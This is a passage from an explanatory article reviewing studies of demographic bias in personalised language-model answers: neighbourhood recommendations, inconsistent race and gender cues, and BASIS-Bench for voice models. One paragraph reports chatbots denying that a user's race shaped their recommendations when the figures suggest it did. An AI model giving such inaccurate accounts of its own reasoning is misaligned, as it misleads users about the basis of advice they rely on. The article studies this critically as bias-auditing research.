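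The effect of jobs and hobbies is harder to interpret. Kantharuban and colleagues treat them as unintended signals of race, but a hobby is also a preference. Someone who surfs has a reason to live near the beach, and if beach neighbourhoods have more white residents, the white share of the recommended neighbourhoods rises even if the model infers nothing about race. Their baseline included generic interests such as playing sports, but these can't show whether the model is responding to the hobby or to an assumed race. A better test would give the same hobby to users who state different races.

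The chatbots were also asked whether the user's race had influenced their recommendations. For non-white users, they nearly always answered yes if the user had stated a race, but did so at most 7.7% of the time if the user had only implied one. Even when a chatbot answered no, its recommendations matched the user's race more closely than the default ones did. When Gemini answered no to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were 17.8% Black on average, compared with 11.3% by default.

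Kantharuban and colleagues say that the models obscure the influence of race. The models' denials of that influence are unreliable, but some may be accurate if the hobby itself led to the recommendation. A model also generates its explanation after the recommendation, and the explanation may not describe how the model produced that recommendation.

### Different cues for the same group

If the correct answer to a request doesn't depend on the user's identity, testers can detect bias without knowing what the user wants. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) told older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, that the user had one of 31 identities. The models' accuracy on school subjects varied with the identity, which is hard to defend. Their willingness to answer unsafe requests also varied, and most models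 were more careful with minors, which seems appropriate.

Users can signal an identity without stating it. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four cues for Black and white users and for men and women: first names, African American dialect (for race only), earlier conversations with real people from each group, and explicit labels. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 with 14.8 million prompts. The users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone had broken the law, and the researchers chose cases in which race and gender should make no difference.

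For each prompt, they measured how much a cue changed the answer compared with no cue. They then calculated how strongly the changes from two cues correlated across prompts.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists, same race | 0.99 |
| Names and explicit labels, same race | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues, same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues, same race | 0.49 |
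| Same type of cue, different races | 0.98 |

In the last row, changing the user's race made less difference than changing the type of cue. The format may be part of the reason, since the name appeared in an extra line before the request, and adding that line could affect the answer whatever the name was. A control with an equally long line about something irrelevant would show how much of the change comes from the format.

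Conclusions about bias also depended on the cue. Tonneau and colleagues looked at nine combinations of model and task. In eight, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured white users, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The direction of the gender difference also reversed between cues in eight of the nine. A study using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial difference 32% of the time, and about the gender difference 23%.

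These numbers show the direction of each difference but not its size. With hundreds of thousands of prompts, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, and names and earlier conversations usually produced almost equal outcomes. A result that most cues agree on isn't necessarily right. Still, if one auditor tested only names and reported that a model "favours white users", another who tested dialect could easily contradict them.

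The results are inconsistent partly because the cues differ in strength. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of explicitly labelled Black users, 9% to 36% of those with names common among Black Americans, and under 2% of those represented by earlier conversations. The race it inferred affected its salary advice more than the race the cue was meant to signal. The advice differed by about $1,240 between users it identified as Black and those it identified as white. The inferred race had no clear effect on its medical or legal advice.

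Another reason is that cues carry other information. Earlier conversations made the prompts longer and more complex, while dialect lowered their reading level. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, but dialect changed its results by 4% to 8%, the largest effect of dialect in any model. Tonneau and colleagues take this as evidence that wording can affect advice without any inference about race. That is plausible, but OLMo may have inferred race without naming it, since Neplenbroek and colleagues found that, when asked directly, models seldom report what they have inferred.

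Dialect had little effect in Kantharuban and colleagues' study, probably because they changed only a few phrases, while Tonneau and colleagues rewrote whole requests. The tasks differed too, so the results don't conflict.

The same confound could add to the accuracy gap in preference benchmarks, because the conversations for each kind of preference may differ in topic. Tonneau and colleagues report that later work by Neplenbroek's group found the topic of earlier conversations to be an important predictor of a model's advice.

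### When a voice should change the answer

Voice assistants can roughly estimate a speaker's age from their voice, and the speaker can't easily hide it. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* introduces BASIS-Bench, a test of eight speech models that separates useful adaptation from stereotyping by whether the user asked for an answer suited to them. If they did, the model should use their age or gender; otherwise, a response based on a stereotype about either trait counts as bias.

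In the stereotyping test, a model receives a sentence and chooses a continuation. For example, after a speaker says they work at a design agency, one option might be that they stick to traditional patterns and another that they experiment boldly. As in StereoSet, the ideal is an even split between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical choices. In the personalisation test for age, the model must answer in a playful style for children and an expert style for adults. For gender, it must choose between options such as a men's and a women's watch.

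The test compares voice alone with voice plus a written label such as "elderly". The results are for Qwen3-Omni, one of the best models at recognising speakers.

| Qwen3-Omni | Voice only | Voice and label |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical choice for elderly men | 53% | 85% |
| Stereotypical choice for younger men | 46% | 67% |
| Adult style for adults | 26% | 82% |
| Child style for children | 87% | 100% |
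| Men's option for men | 40% | 98% |
| Women's option for women | 82% | 100% |

From the voice alone, the model hardly stereotyped elderly men, but it also adapted badly when asked to, giving most adults the playful style meant for children. In a separate test, it recognised the age group of 88% of elderly speakers and 75% of adults, so an inability to detect age doesn't explain the poor adaptation. The written label improved personalisation but greatly increased stereotyping. It had a similar effect with text alone, so the stereotypes probably come mostly from the underlying language model. Across the eight models, the label raised stereotypical choices by an average of 20 points for elderly men but only about 5 for women.

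Under this rule, nobody has to decide which stereotypes are accurate, but it is too strict for some cases. A seven-year-old who asks why the sky is blue will rarely request an answer suited to their age, but would still benefit from a simple explanation. The personalisation test also makes assumptions. Many adults would prefer a plain answer to an expert one. In another example, the women's watch is 34 millimetres wide and the men's is 42, and the test would count it as a mistake to give the larger one to a woman who likes large watches.

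### Connecting identity to preferences

Apart from the medical, salary and legal questions, most of these tests, like the watch example, record how answers vary with identity but not what the person wanted. Two Black students may receive the same list of historically Black universities when only one wanted it, and the demographic share would be the same for both. Preference benchmarks can distinguish these students, but they usually don't measure which identity the model has assumed.

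That identity can change how we interpret an accuracy gap. When a model guesses from demographics, the probability that it suggests something depends on which group it assumes:

P(suggestion) = sum over groups of P(model assumes the group) × P(suggestion if it assumes that group)

Suppose the headset makes the model assume a young man in 60% of conversations and an older woman in 40%. If the model suggests video games to 70% of users it assumes are young men and 5% of those it assumes are older women, it will suggest them to this woman 44% of the time (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 5%). A benchmark would count these suggestions as correct for an anti-stereotypical preference, even though the model reached them through a stereotype about young men. The accuracy gap would then understate how much the model relies on stereotypes. Its mistake about who she is might become apparent only when she asked for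 an exercise plan and received one designed for a 25-year-old man.

A researcher could test for this with PersonaMem-v2 by running an open model on the histories, recording which group it assumes each user belongs to, and then stating the user's real identity just before the question. If accuracy on anti-stereotypical preferences fell, some of the earlier correct answers probably came from mistaking the user for a member of another group. The fall could also come from stereotypes about the real group, so the researcher would need to compare users whose identity the model had guessed wrongly with those whose identity it had guessed correctly.
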